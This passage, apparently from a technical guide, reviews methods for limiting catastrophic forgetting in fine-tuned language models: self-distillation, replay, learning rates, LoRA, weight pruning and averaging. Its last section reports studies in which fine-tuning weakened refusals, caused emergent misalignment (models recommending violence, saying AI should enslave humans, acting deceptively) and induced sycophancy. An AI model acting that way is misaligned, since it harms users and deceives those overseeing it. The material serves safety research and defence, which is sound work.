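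*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most direct challenge to on-policy training. The study trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. Changing one factor at a time, it compared text written by the student with text written by the teacher, and the teacher supplied the target probabilities in both cases. The source of the text made little difference to forgetting. At a low learning rate, the average score on seven general tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. The best target-task accuracy was also nearly the same, at 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

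This result is consistent with the digit experiments, although it may first appear to conflict with them. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers determine both the contexts it trains on and the target it moves towards, whereas in distillation they determine only the contexts, because the teacher sets the target. The main benefit of on-policy data may therefore be that it gives the model a target close to its current behaviour, which a developer can sometimes get with less computation. Forward KL worked well with text from either the teacher or the student, while reverse KL was much more sensitive to the choice and worked better with the student's text.

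KL divergence on the new task is worth tracking to compare runs on that task, and a sudden rise is a reason to run the full test suite early. Tracking KL cannot replace the suite, and a value that was harmless on one task may be harmful on another.

### On-policy self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many developers have only a set of good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the examples to turn the model into its own teacher. Rewriting self-distillation also shows the model an example answer, but it prepares its training text in advance. Here the model writes without seeing the example:

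1. The model, acting as the student, receives a question x and writes an answer y.
2. A copy of the model, acting as the teacher, receives the same question with a demonstration c, the example answer from the dataset. A prompt asks it for a response of its own.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes next-token probabilities at every position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
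5. The teacher's weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ, by the rule φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ, with α between 0.01 and 0.05.

The loss for one answer is

$$L=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

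Suppose the student writes "The office is in London." For the first four words, the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's, so the loss is small. After "in", the teacher, which has the demonstration in its context, predicts "Leeds", so most of the update corrects the city. The model can learn the fact without copying the example's wording.

The method works only if the teacher can use the demonstration well. On a tool-use dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with the right demonstration in its prompt. The KL divergence between this teacher and the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher therefore gave correct answers while staying fairly close to the original model's behaviour.

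The table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on six general tests. "SFT, then repair" adds a second training stage with the original model as the teacher.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

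On all three tasks, the model learned the most and forgot the least when trained with on-policy self-distillation. The method also worked well for teaching new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

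These figures probably overstate the method's advantage over careful use of SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which favours settings that cause more forgetting. They also did not compare the method with SFT plus replay or a KL penalty on general text. *MixSD* mostly preserved more of the model's earlier behaviour.

#### Costs and limits

Because the model generates answers during training, the method took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, which is weaker in small models. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using the method to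 turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first, since this requires a large change in how the model writes.

The student can also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher because the student is given no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss mostly prevented this.

Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, part of the documentation for Tinker, reports an independent test. The company used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tool use and then measured its accuracy on tool use and science. Before this training, the model scored 61.9% on tool use and 46.4% on science.

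| Learning rate | SFT: tool use, science | On-policy self-distillation: tool use, science |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8.3, 36.9 | 63.9, 45.2 |
| 0.0005 | 67.0, 29.2 | 66.0, 46.6 |
| 0.001 | 69.1, 37.1 | 67.0, 53.7 |

SFT lowered science scores by 9 to 17 points, while on-policy self-distillation lowered them by at most about one point. Thinking Machines calls the 8.3% score anomalous. The other tool-use gains, of 2 to 7 points, are small for a test that appears to have only 97 questions.

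The company then trained the same models on science and tested how well they could still use tools. At the middle learning rate, SFT scored 68.0% on tool use against 61.9% for on-policy self-distillation, and science scores were almost equal. At the highest rate, tool use fell to 8.3% with SFT and to 35.1% with on-policy self-distillation. SFT can therefore do just as well at the right learning rate, but on-policy self-distillation is less sensitive to a poor choice of rate. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping the teacher frozen worked about as well as updating it. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that a frozen teacher worked worse, and that training was unstable when the teacher was always identical to the current student.

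#### Models that reason at length

According to the Tinker documentation, the method will probably work poorly on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models that reason at length, unless the developer regenerates the demonstrations for those models. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on mathematics, showing the teacher full solutions. When allowed long answers, all five scored lower on three mathematics competitions than before training, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as before or better.

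When the teacher has already seen the solution, it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" or "maybe" at points where the student writes them and reconsiders, so training discourages them. The trained models checked and corrected their work less often, even after accounting for their shorter answers. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with reasoning switched off scored 59.0% when tested with reasoning switched on, almost the same as its original 59.1%.

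Shenfeld and colleagues reported that training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model on answers it produced during training raised its score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. Training on its own answers also made the model's responses about 9% shorter, and the experiment did not test whether it had become worse at long mathematics problems. A reasoning model can evidently improve on the new task while losing some of its habit of checking itself, so the test suite should include hard problems with a generous token limit.

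In the same study, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model with a larger teacher. The student's average score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The student wrote its own answers in both cases, so the harm came from showing the teacher the solution.

### Restoring lost behaviour with the earlier model as teacher

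On-policy distillation can also repair damage after fine-tuning. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. To protect the model's behaviour, it mixed the documents with self-generated replay, which consisted of the original model's answers to requests from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. Using at least 30% replay preserved most of the instruction following, but no proportion preserved all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot some of its earlier behaviour.

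The company then added a second stage, which used none of the documents:

1. The fine-tuned model answers requests from Tulu 3.
2. The original Qwen3-8B reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the original model considers more likely than the fine-tuned model does, and lowers the probability of the others.

The signal for token yₜ is

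$$a_t=\log p_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the fine-tuned model opens a reply with a document heading to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 and the original model assigns 0.02, the signal is about −3.4 and the update makes the heading less likely. On average, these updates lower the reverse KL divergence from the original model.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
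|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% replay | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then repaired | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the six points lost in instruction following. Knowledge of the documents also rose, although the second stage taught nothing about them, perhaps because the model became better at answering questions. The original model scored only 18% on questions about the documents and would be a bad teacher for them, so a developer should keep such questions out of the repair stage.

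Shenfeld and colleagues tested the same repair, and the "SFT, then repair" row above shows their results. The repair recovered between 45% and 81% of the average performance lost on general tests and changed accuracy on the new tasks by at most 0.2 points. On-policy self-distillation did better on both the general tests and the new tasks, but repair works on a model that has already been fine-tuned, provided the original is still available.

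An earlier version of the same model is a convenient teacher. It needs no demonstrations, so it doesn't rely on a solution the student can't see, which would discourage the student from checking its own work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation succeeds only when teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns, which is likely when one began as a copy of the other.

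However, the method has the weakness of reverse KL. If a model has stopped refusing a certain kind of request, its answers contain no refusals for the teacher to reinforce. Thinking Machines reports repairing only the model that had fallen to 79%, and the one at 45% would have been a harder test. If a behaviour has almost disappeared, replay with a forward KL penalty is the better first step.

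## Setting the learning rate and restricting which weights change

A developer can also limit how far the weights move. The simplest way is to lower the learning rate, a setting every training run already requires.

### Why smaller steps forget less

Marek and colleagues measured how the fine-tuning learning rate affects forgetting in models with 6 million parameters. They pretrained each model on English until it reached a fixed loss, then trained it on Spanish until it reached the same loss there, so every run learned the same amount. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting of English, with or without replay. Once the rate was low enough, however, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

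In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) trained four models of about a billion parameters on assistant conversations and compared checkpoints with equal training loss. The models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal states had moved further from the original model's. Most of this difference arose early in training. Their explanation is that a longer step shifts the internal states roughly in proportion to its length, but the improvement in training loss tails off because the step starts to overshoot.

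Suppose every step of size s shifts the internal states by s and lowers the new loss by s − s²/2. Lowering the loss by 1 in total then requires the following.

| Step size | Steps needed | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | about 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | about 100.5 | 1.005 |

Cutting the step size from 1 to 0.1 nearly halves the shift. Cutting it again reduces the shift by less than 5% and takes almost ten times as many steps. Marek and colleagues observed the same pattern.

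When Marek and colleagues mixed replay text into each batch, their models reached the Spanish target quickly at a high learning rate, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. Developers can therefore train faster if they have good replay text, but should otherwise accept a slower run.

### Whether a low rate costs accuracy

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned the new task much less well. The paper's method instead sets the rate in inverse proportion to the square root of each batch's loss, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. Training therefore takes its smallest steps when the loss is highest, which is usually at the start.

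Joshi and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary low learning rates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for two passes over each dataset and chose the settings with the largest gain on the new task minus the drop in earlier performance. Below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, smaller batches usually learned as much as larger ones or more, because they allow more updates per pass, and they did not seem to cause extra forgetting. The table compares SFT with on-policy self-distillation, in percentage points.

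| New task | SFT: gain, drop | On-policy self-distillation: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.7 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Shenfeld and colleagues had reported drops of 12.1 points for chemistry and 9.5 for tool use after SFT on much the same data. Much of the advantage they found for on-policy self-distillation therefore came from the settings they chose for SFT. But some of the advantage is real, because when the developer allowed a drop of at most 3 points, on-policy self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam questions and SFT gained only 7.3.

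A low rate therefore barely reduced performance on two tasks but reduced it substantially on the third. Even with a third pass, training at a low rate did not fully match two passes at a higher one. Three passes is still a short run, though, and the Spanish experiments suggest that a low rate may need many times more steps.

To find a good learning rate in fewer runs, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a rate in the middle of the range. If scores on earlier abilities drop by more than two points, the developer tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time, and then tries a larger batch at the best rate. This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and for the bar exam its gain minus drop was within 2.7 points of the best. The developer still needs to test earlier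 abilities, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others.

The choice of optimiser also affects forgetting. Liu and colleagues pretrained small GPT-2 models with either AdamW, a common variant of Adam, or the newer Muon, then fine-tuned each model with both. Fine-tuning with the same optimiser as in pretraining always gave the better balance of learning and forgetting. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more.

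### When the model has no room left

Careful settings cannot help a model that has no capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so their 6-million-parameter model would hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They pretrained one copy on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with a KL penalty on replay text. The copy pretrained on less text improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

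The same small model could not reach a low loss on both languages even when trained on them together until it stopped improving, so the order of training was not the cause. In further tests, a weak penalty let every model reach the Spanish target but caused severe forgetting, while a strong one kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target within 100 passes. Larger models had less trouble, although replay made more difference than size did.

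Few large models are this saturated. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, roughly a ninth as many as the saturated model. Limited capacity is more likely to be a problem in very small models, some of which were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Long pretraining can also make a model fragile. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter.

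In a simpler test, the team added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Noise carries no new information, so a lack of room for new information can't fully explain the extra damage.

Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining makes a model more prone to forgetting when it is later fine-tuned. Lowering it leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss landscape, where a small change in the weights alters its predictions more. In one model whose rate stayed constant until a final decline, forgetting under fine-tuning rose suddenly when the decline began. But Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, and those pretrained for longer were more fragile, so the length of pretraining seems to matter as well. Someone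 who downloads a finished model cannot change either factor, but can choose a larger model or fine-tune at a lower learning rate.

### LoRA

LoRA adds a trained low-rank term to the frozen weights W₀, so for an input x the layer computes

$$Wx=W_0x+\rho\,B(Ax)$$

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B turns these into a change in the layer's output. B usually starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and B together hold 8,192 × r weights, which is 0.8% of the number in the original matrix at rank 16 and 12.5% at rank 256.

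If Ax is zero, LoRA leaves the layer's output for x unchanged. But training fits A to the new task without using old inputs, so nothing keeps Ax near zero for them.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, searching for the best learning rate for each method. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on programming problems and 54.5% on three tests of common sense and science. LoRA with rank 256 scored 22.4% and 61.7%. After mathematics training, high-rank LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. For the same amount of learning, LoRA seemed to forget less than full fine-tuning on code but more on mathematics.

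In the experiment with mathematical text described earlier, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. Their model and training set were much smaller, and they measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text instead of by multiple-choice tests. The most important difference is probably the learning rate. Marek and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for every method, but the best rate for LoRA can be much higher than for full fine-tuning, and was ten times higher in one experiment by Han and colleagues. A rate that is too low for LoRA would explain why it learned less, but not why it forgot more. It may have forgotten more because it can change each layer in only a few directions and so needed larger changes in those directions. Marek and colleagues ran each method only once, so their result mainly shows that LoRA doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

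Other evidence is also mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less on Llama 2 7B even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but it found exceptions when testing different learning rates on a smaller model. Liu and colleagues compared many learning rates and checkpoints, and found that full fine-tuning was better than LoRA throughout and that higher LoRA ranks were generally better than lower ones.

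Some of LoRA's protection against forgetting may come from the fact that it freezes the output layer, which converts internal states into token scores, by default. When Han and colleagues taught a small Qwen model Korean with LoRA, the loss on old text rose by 0.121 nats. When they also trained the output layer at the same learning rate, the loss rose by 2.820 nats.

LoRA is a good way to save memory, but a developer should measure its effect on forgetting rather than assume one. Later sections cover variants that keep the updates for successive tasks orthogonal or remove the parts of an update that would weaken refusals.

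### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation pulls the weights back towards their old values by adding a quadratic penalty to the new loss:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here θ₀,ᵢ is the weight's value in the reference model, and Fᵢ is its importance, measured as the average squared gradient of the log-probability on old data. A weight is important if a small change to it would noticeably alter the model's predictions.

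Suppose a model has two weights with importances of 9 and 1, and the new task needs their changes, d₁ and d₂, to add up to 1. The new loss is ½(d₁ + d₂ − 1)², and the old loss rises by ½(9d₁² + d₂²).

| Penalty | d₁ | d₂ | Sum (target 1) | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Ordinary training changes both weights equally because they affect the new loss equally. The light penalty shifts most of the change to the unimportant weight, which removes about 70% of the damage and still leaves the task almost fully learned. The heavier penalty stops the model about halfway to learning the task.

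The importances describe the old loss exactly in this example, but only approximately in a real model. For small changes Δ, the forward KL divergence from the reference model is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F, so it misses interactions between weights. If the old loss in the example also contained the term 2d₁d₂, the light penalty would produce the same changes, but the old loss would rise by 0.53 instead of 0.38. The importances can also become outdated as the weights move away from the values at which the developer measured them.

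Another reason weight importance is an indirect guide to behaviour is that it averages over the old data, so weights that matter only for a rare behaviour, such as refusing, will look unimportant. The method also needs old data, which is why Han and colleagues left it out of their comparison of methods that work without any. A developer could measure importance on text the reference model generates, but a KL penalty on that text would compare the predictions directly, without the approximation.

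Evidence is mixed on whether importance identifies the right weights. *MixSD* found that forgetting was better predicted by changes to weights that especially affected the model's predictions than by the total distance the weights moved. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) used gradients for a different purpose, to choose which 10% of the weights in LoRA's B matrices to train on five tasks in turn. Training a random 10% caused less forgetting. But training the gradient-chosen weights produced better learning on every task in all seven repetitions, so it may have changed the model more. The comparison therefore doesn't show which choice causes less forgetting when the tasks are learned equally well.

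### Slowing the output layer

Han and colleagues propose a much narrower change. Each token has its own row of weights in the output layer. If a token never appears in the new text, every training position pushes its score down slightly and nothing pushes it back up. These gradients are tiny, but Adam rescales them. Its step for each weight is roughly

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

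where m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. When the gradient keeps the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, so the weight moves by almost the full learning rate however small the gradient is.

The remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. A weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ then takes 0.05% of a full step, down from 83%. Weights with much larger gradients slow down less, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

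Han and colleagues tested this method by training eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven of them, it removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting, with little or no loss of learning on average. The eighth model collapsed at its best learning rate, so they tested it at a lower one. The method also combined well with replay, judged by the rise in loss on old text.

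| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.137 | 0.400 |
| 1% replay | 0.099 | 0.246 |
| Raised ε | 0.042 | 0.228 |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.102 |

The benefit depends on the new text lacking tokens that are common in the old. On Alpaca, an English instruction dataset, the change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. A developer can estimate the risk in advance by counting the positions in a sample of old text whose token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. The main results measure loss on text, so they do not show whether the method preserves refusals or instruction following.

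### Training only selected layers

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which gather information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In many models, a feed-forward layer has three matrices. The gate and up matrices detect patterns, and the down matrix writes the result back into the model's internal state.

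In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested which weights to train in models that read images and text. They taught each model five skills in turn, including counting objects, identifying birds and reading clocks, and tracked its scores on eight general tests. The table gives results in percentage points.

| Weights trained | Gain on new skills | Drop on general tests |
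|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 31.8 | 23.3 |
| Image encoder | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Attention layers | 24.9 | 0.6 |
| Gate and up matrices | 30.5 | 2.1 |

Training only the gate and up matrices kept almost all the gain and avoided most of the forgetting. The team attributes the forgetting to a shift in what the model tends to output. Training the feed-forward layers on counting made the model more likely to put numbers in ordinary picture captions, and its general scores fell. Training the attention layers caused little of this. Some lost ability also returned when the model learned another skill, which is consistent with the counting habit having only hidden it.

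A choice of layers that works for one model and dataset may not work for others. Han and colleagues froze parts of three text-only models during instruction tuning. With Korean instructions, freezing attention in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model reduced forgetting by 43% with almost no loss of learning, while freezing the feed-forward layers reduced forgetting by 8% and learning by 23%. With English instructions, the feed-forward layers accounted for more of the forgetting than attention did in all three models. Freezing the bottom layers, which Zheng and colleagues had recommended, reduced learning and increased forgetting when Han and colleagues taught a Qwen model Korean. A developer should therefore try two or three choices of layers on the actual task and compare them with full fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

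### Pruning the change after training

Some methods undo part of the weight change after fine-tuning. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, first tried keeping only the largest changes and returning the other weights to their old values. They could undo 90% of the changes without hurting performance on the new task, but serious forgetting remained. Undoing more reduced the forgetting but also worsened performance on the new task.

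They suspected that a change does more harm when it is large compared with the original weight. Their method therefore scores each change ΔW by

$$S=|\Delta W|-\overline{|W_0|}\,\frac{|\Delta W|}{|W_0|}=|\Delta W|\left(1-\frac{\overline{|W_0|}}{|W_0|}\right)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the matrix, and it keeps only the changes with the highest scores. If the average weight is 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0005 on a weight of 0.04 but −0.001 on a weight of 0.01. The method thus prefers changes to weights that were already large.

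The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on five tasks. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average on four general tests, which was 62.0 before training. The averaging column refers to the method described below.

| New task | Full fine-tuning | Averaged weights | LoRA | Pruned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inference (RTE) | 89.0, 14.0 | 88.9, 43.3 | 86.6, 62.0 | 89.7, 62.4 |
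| Short answers (WikiQA) | 96.6, 12.4 | 95.8, 12.6 | 95.5, 62.0 | 96.4, 62.9 |
| Common sense (Winogrande) | 82.0, 17.1 | 83.0, 50.5 | 81.0, 61.4 | 82.4, 61.8 |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 64.6, 15.6 | 63.9, 47.3 | 64.8, 59.5 | 63.7, 60.6 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 63.6, 45.0 | 64.7, 53.8 | 64.0, 56.5 | 64.3, 61.7 |

Pruning kept the new ability and restored nearly all the general performance. It also helped after LoRA training. Undoing 3% of the LoRA change on the medical task raised the general average from 56.5 to 61.5 and lowered the medical score by less than a point.

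However, the fully fine-tuned models are a poor baseline. On four of the five tasks, they could no longer write working code, which suggests that the training was too aggressive or that the models had learned to give only short answers. The comparison did not include replay, so it is unclear how much pruning would add to a well-tuned run.

Han and colleagues had much less success repairing the model after training. In their Korean experiments, removing the common drift from the output rows of unseen tokens recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. They found that other changes made during training had partly compensated for the drift, so removing only the drift left the model unbalanced. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues pruned changes throughout the network and taught much narrower tasks.

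### Averaging old and new weights

The bluntest repair is to move every weight part of the way back. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the averaged model is

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Setting α to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A simple argument favours a value in between. Suppose the old loss is lowest at θ₀, the new loss is lowest at θ, and both are quadratic along the line between them. The old loss then rises in proportion to α², while the model keeps a fraction 1 − (1 − α)² of the new gain. At α = 0.5, it keeps three quarters of the gain with a quarter of the forgetting.

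Real models follow this pattern unevenly. In the 2025 results above, averaging recovered about half of the loss on the medical task and 60% on textual inference without noticeably hurting performance on the new task, but it recovered almost nothing on WikiQA. Zhu and colleagues found that training selected layers did as well as averaging or better. In 2026, Han and colleagues reported that shrinking all the changes evenly caused a gradual decline, whereas editing only the output rows failed abruptly. Shrinking the changes still gave up some new learning in return for less forgetting.

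Averaging is worth trying because it needs no data or further training. A developer who still has the original weights can build models with several values of α and run the full test suite on each. This is easier with LoRA, since averaging the weights is the same as multiplying the adapter's contribution by α.

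## Keeping refusals, honesty and other trained dispositions

Chat models also acquire dispositions in training, such as refusing harmful requests or correcting a user who is wrong. These are harder to protect than test scores. A replay set can include the kinds of mathematics problem that tests contain and users bring, but it cannot cover every situation in which a disposition matters. A model has to refuse dangerous requests that nobody anticipated, in any language and at any point in a conversation, and honesty matters in almost every answer. The protection a replay set gives therefore has to generalise to situations it leaves out.

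Rare failures also matter more. If a fine-tuned model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary question in 1,000, a test of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing the problem. Making the model as cautious as possible is not a solution, because refusing harmless requests is also a fault.

### Lost refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary training data can weaken refusals. They trained two chat models for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, both general instruction datasets, and had GPT-4 judge the answers to harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Dolly did slightly less damage. Adding 250 harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate to 21.8%,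 but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

More aggressive training can weaken refusals with far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for five passes on just 100 Alpaca examples, and harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra refusal training beforehand did not reliably prevent this. In one copy that had received it, harmful answers rose from 0% to 85.7%. These settings also damaged general ability. The original model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss the team describes as mild by comparison. With LoRA, harmful answers stayed at 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

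Opposed gradients explain much other forgetting but only part of this loss. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. After training on these examples, the copy of the model that had received extra refusal training still gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% after training on random examples. Developers therefore cannot rely on screening the new data to prevent the loss.

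The refusals seem to be suppressed rather than erased. In the damaged model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose further. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Results on multiple-choice tests stayed broadly stable after such repairs, but those tests don't measure whether the model now refuses too much.

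Training on answers close to the model's own also helps. Self-distillation, in which the model rewrites the training answers in its own words, preserved more refusals than training on the original answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model generates, usually caused only a small drop in average scores that included safety tests.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment differs from weakened refusals in that the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. Afterwards, 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none before. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans.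 The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The trained models also behaved more deceptively.

These models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A developer therefore has to test for both loss of refusals and broad misalignment. Intent also seems to matter, because the misalignment did not appear on the same questions when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

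Emergent misalignment is not purely a loss of earlier training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had no safety training to forget. Methods for limiting forgetting are still relevant because they keep the model's answers to unrelated questions close to what they were before fine-tuning.

The measurements need careful interpretation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and that models' apparent recovery after only a few good examples was largely an artefact of answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

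### What a few hundred examples can protect

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested how well a small protective dataset works in two settings. In one, they trained Qwen3 8B to give bad medical advice while trying to keep its other answers good, to see whether training can confine a behaviour to one context. The protective data was about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest (HHH) answers.

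In the other setting, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the data asked for the answer, and others proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant in the data always agreed. Training improved the model's mathematics but also made it more sycophantic. It confirmed false claims more often, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This happened most in mathematics but also with capital cities and medical advice. The protective examples showed an assistant correcting users who had named the wrong capital.

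The team compared seven methods.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the protective examples to the training data, in some runs with extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes in the model's predictions on them |
| Representation penalty | Penalises changes in its internal states on them |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each new-task gradient that lies along theirs |
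| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Trains the model to prefer a good answer to a bad one |
| O-LoRA | Keeps the new task's adapter orthogonal to one trained on the protective examples |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the adapter onto the weight difference between the chat model and its base model |

Simply mixing in the HHH examples failed and made the medical model's general answers slightly worse. Giving the HHH examples more weight improved those answers but weakened learning of the medical data. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. In the sycophancy setting, both penalties were promising and gradient projection did best, but results varied widely across six random seeds. O-LoRA did poorly in both settings. No method eliminated the trade-off.

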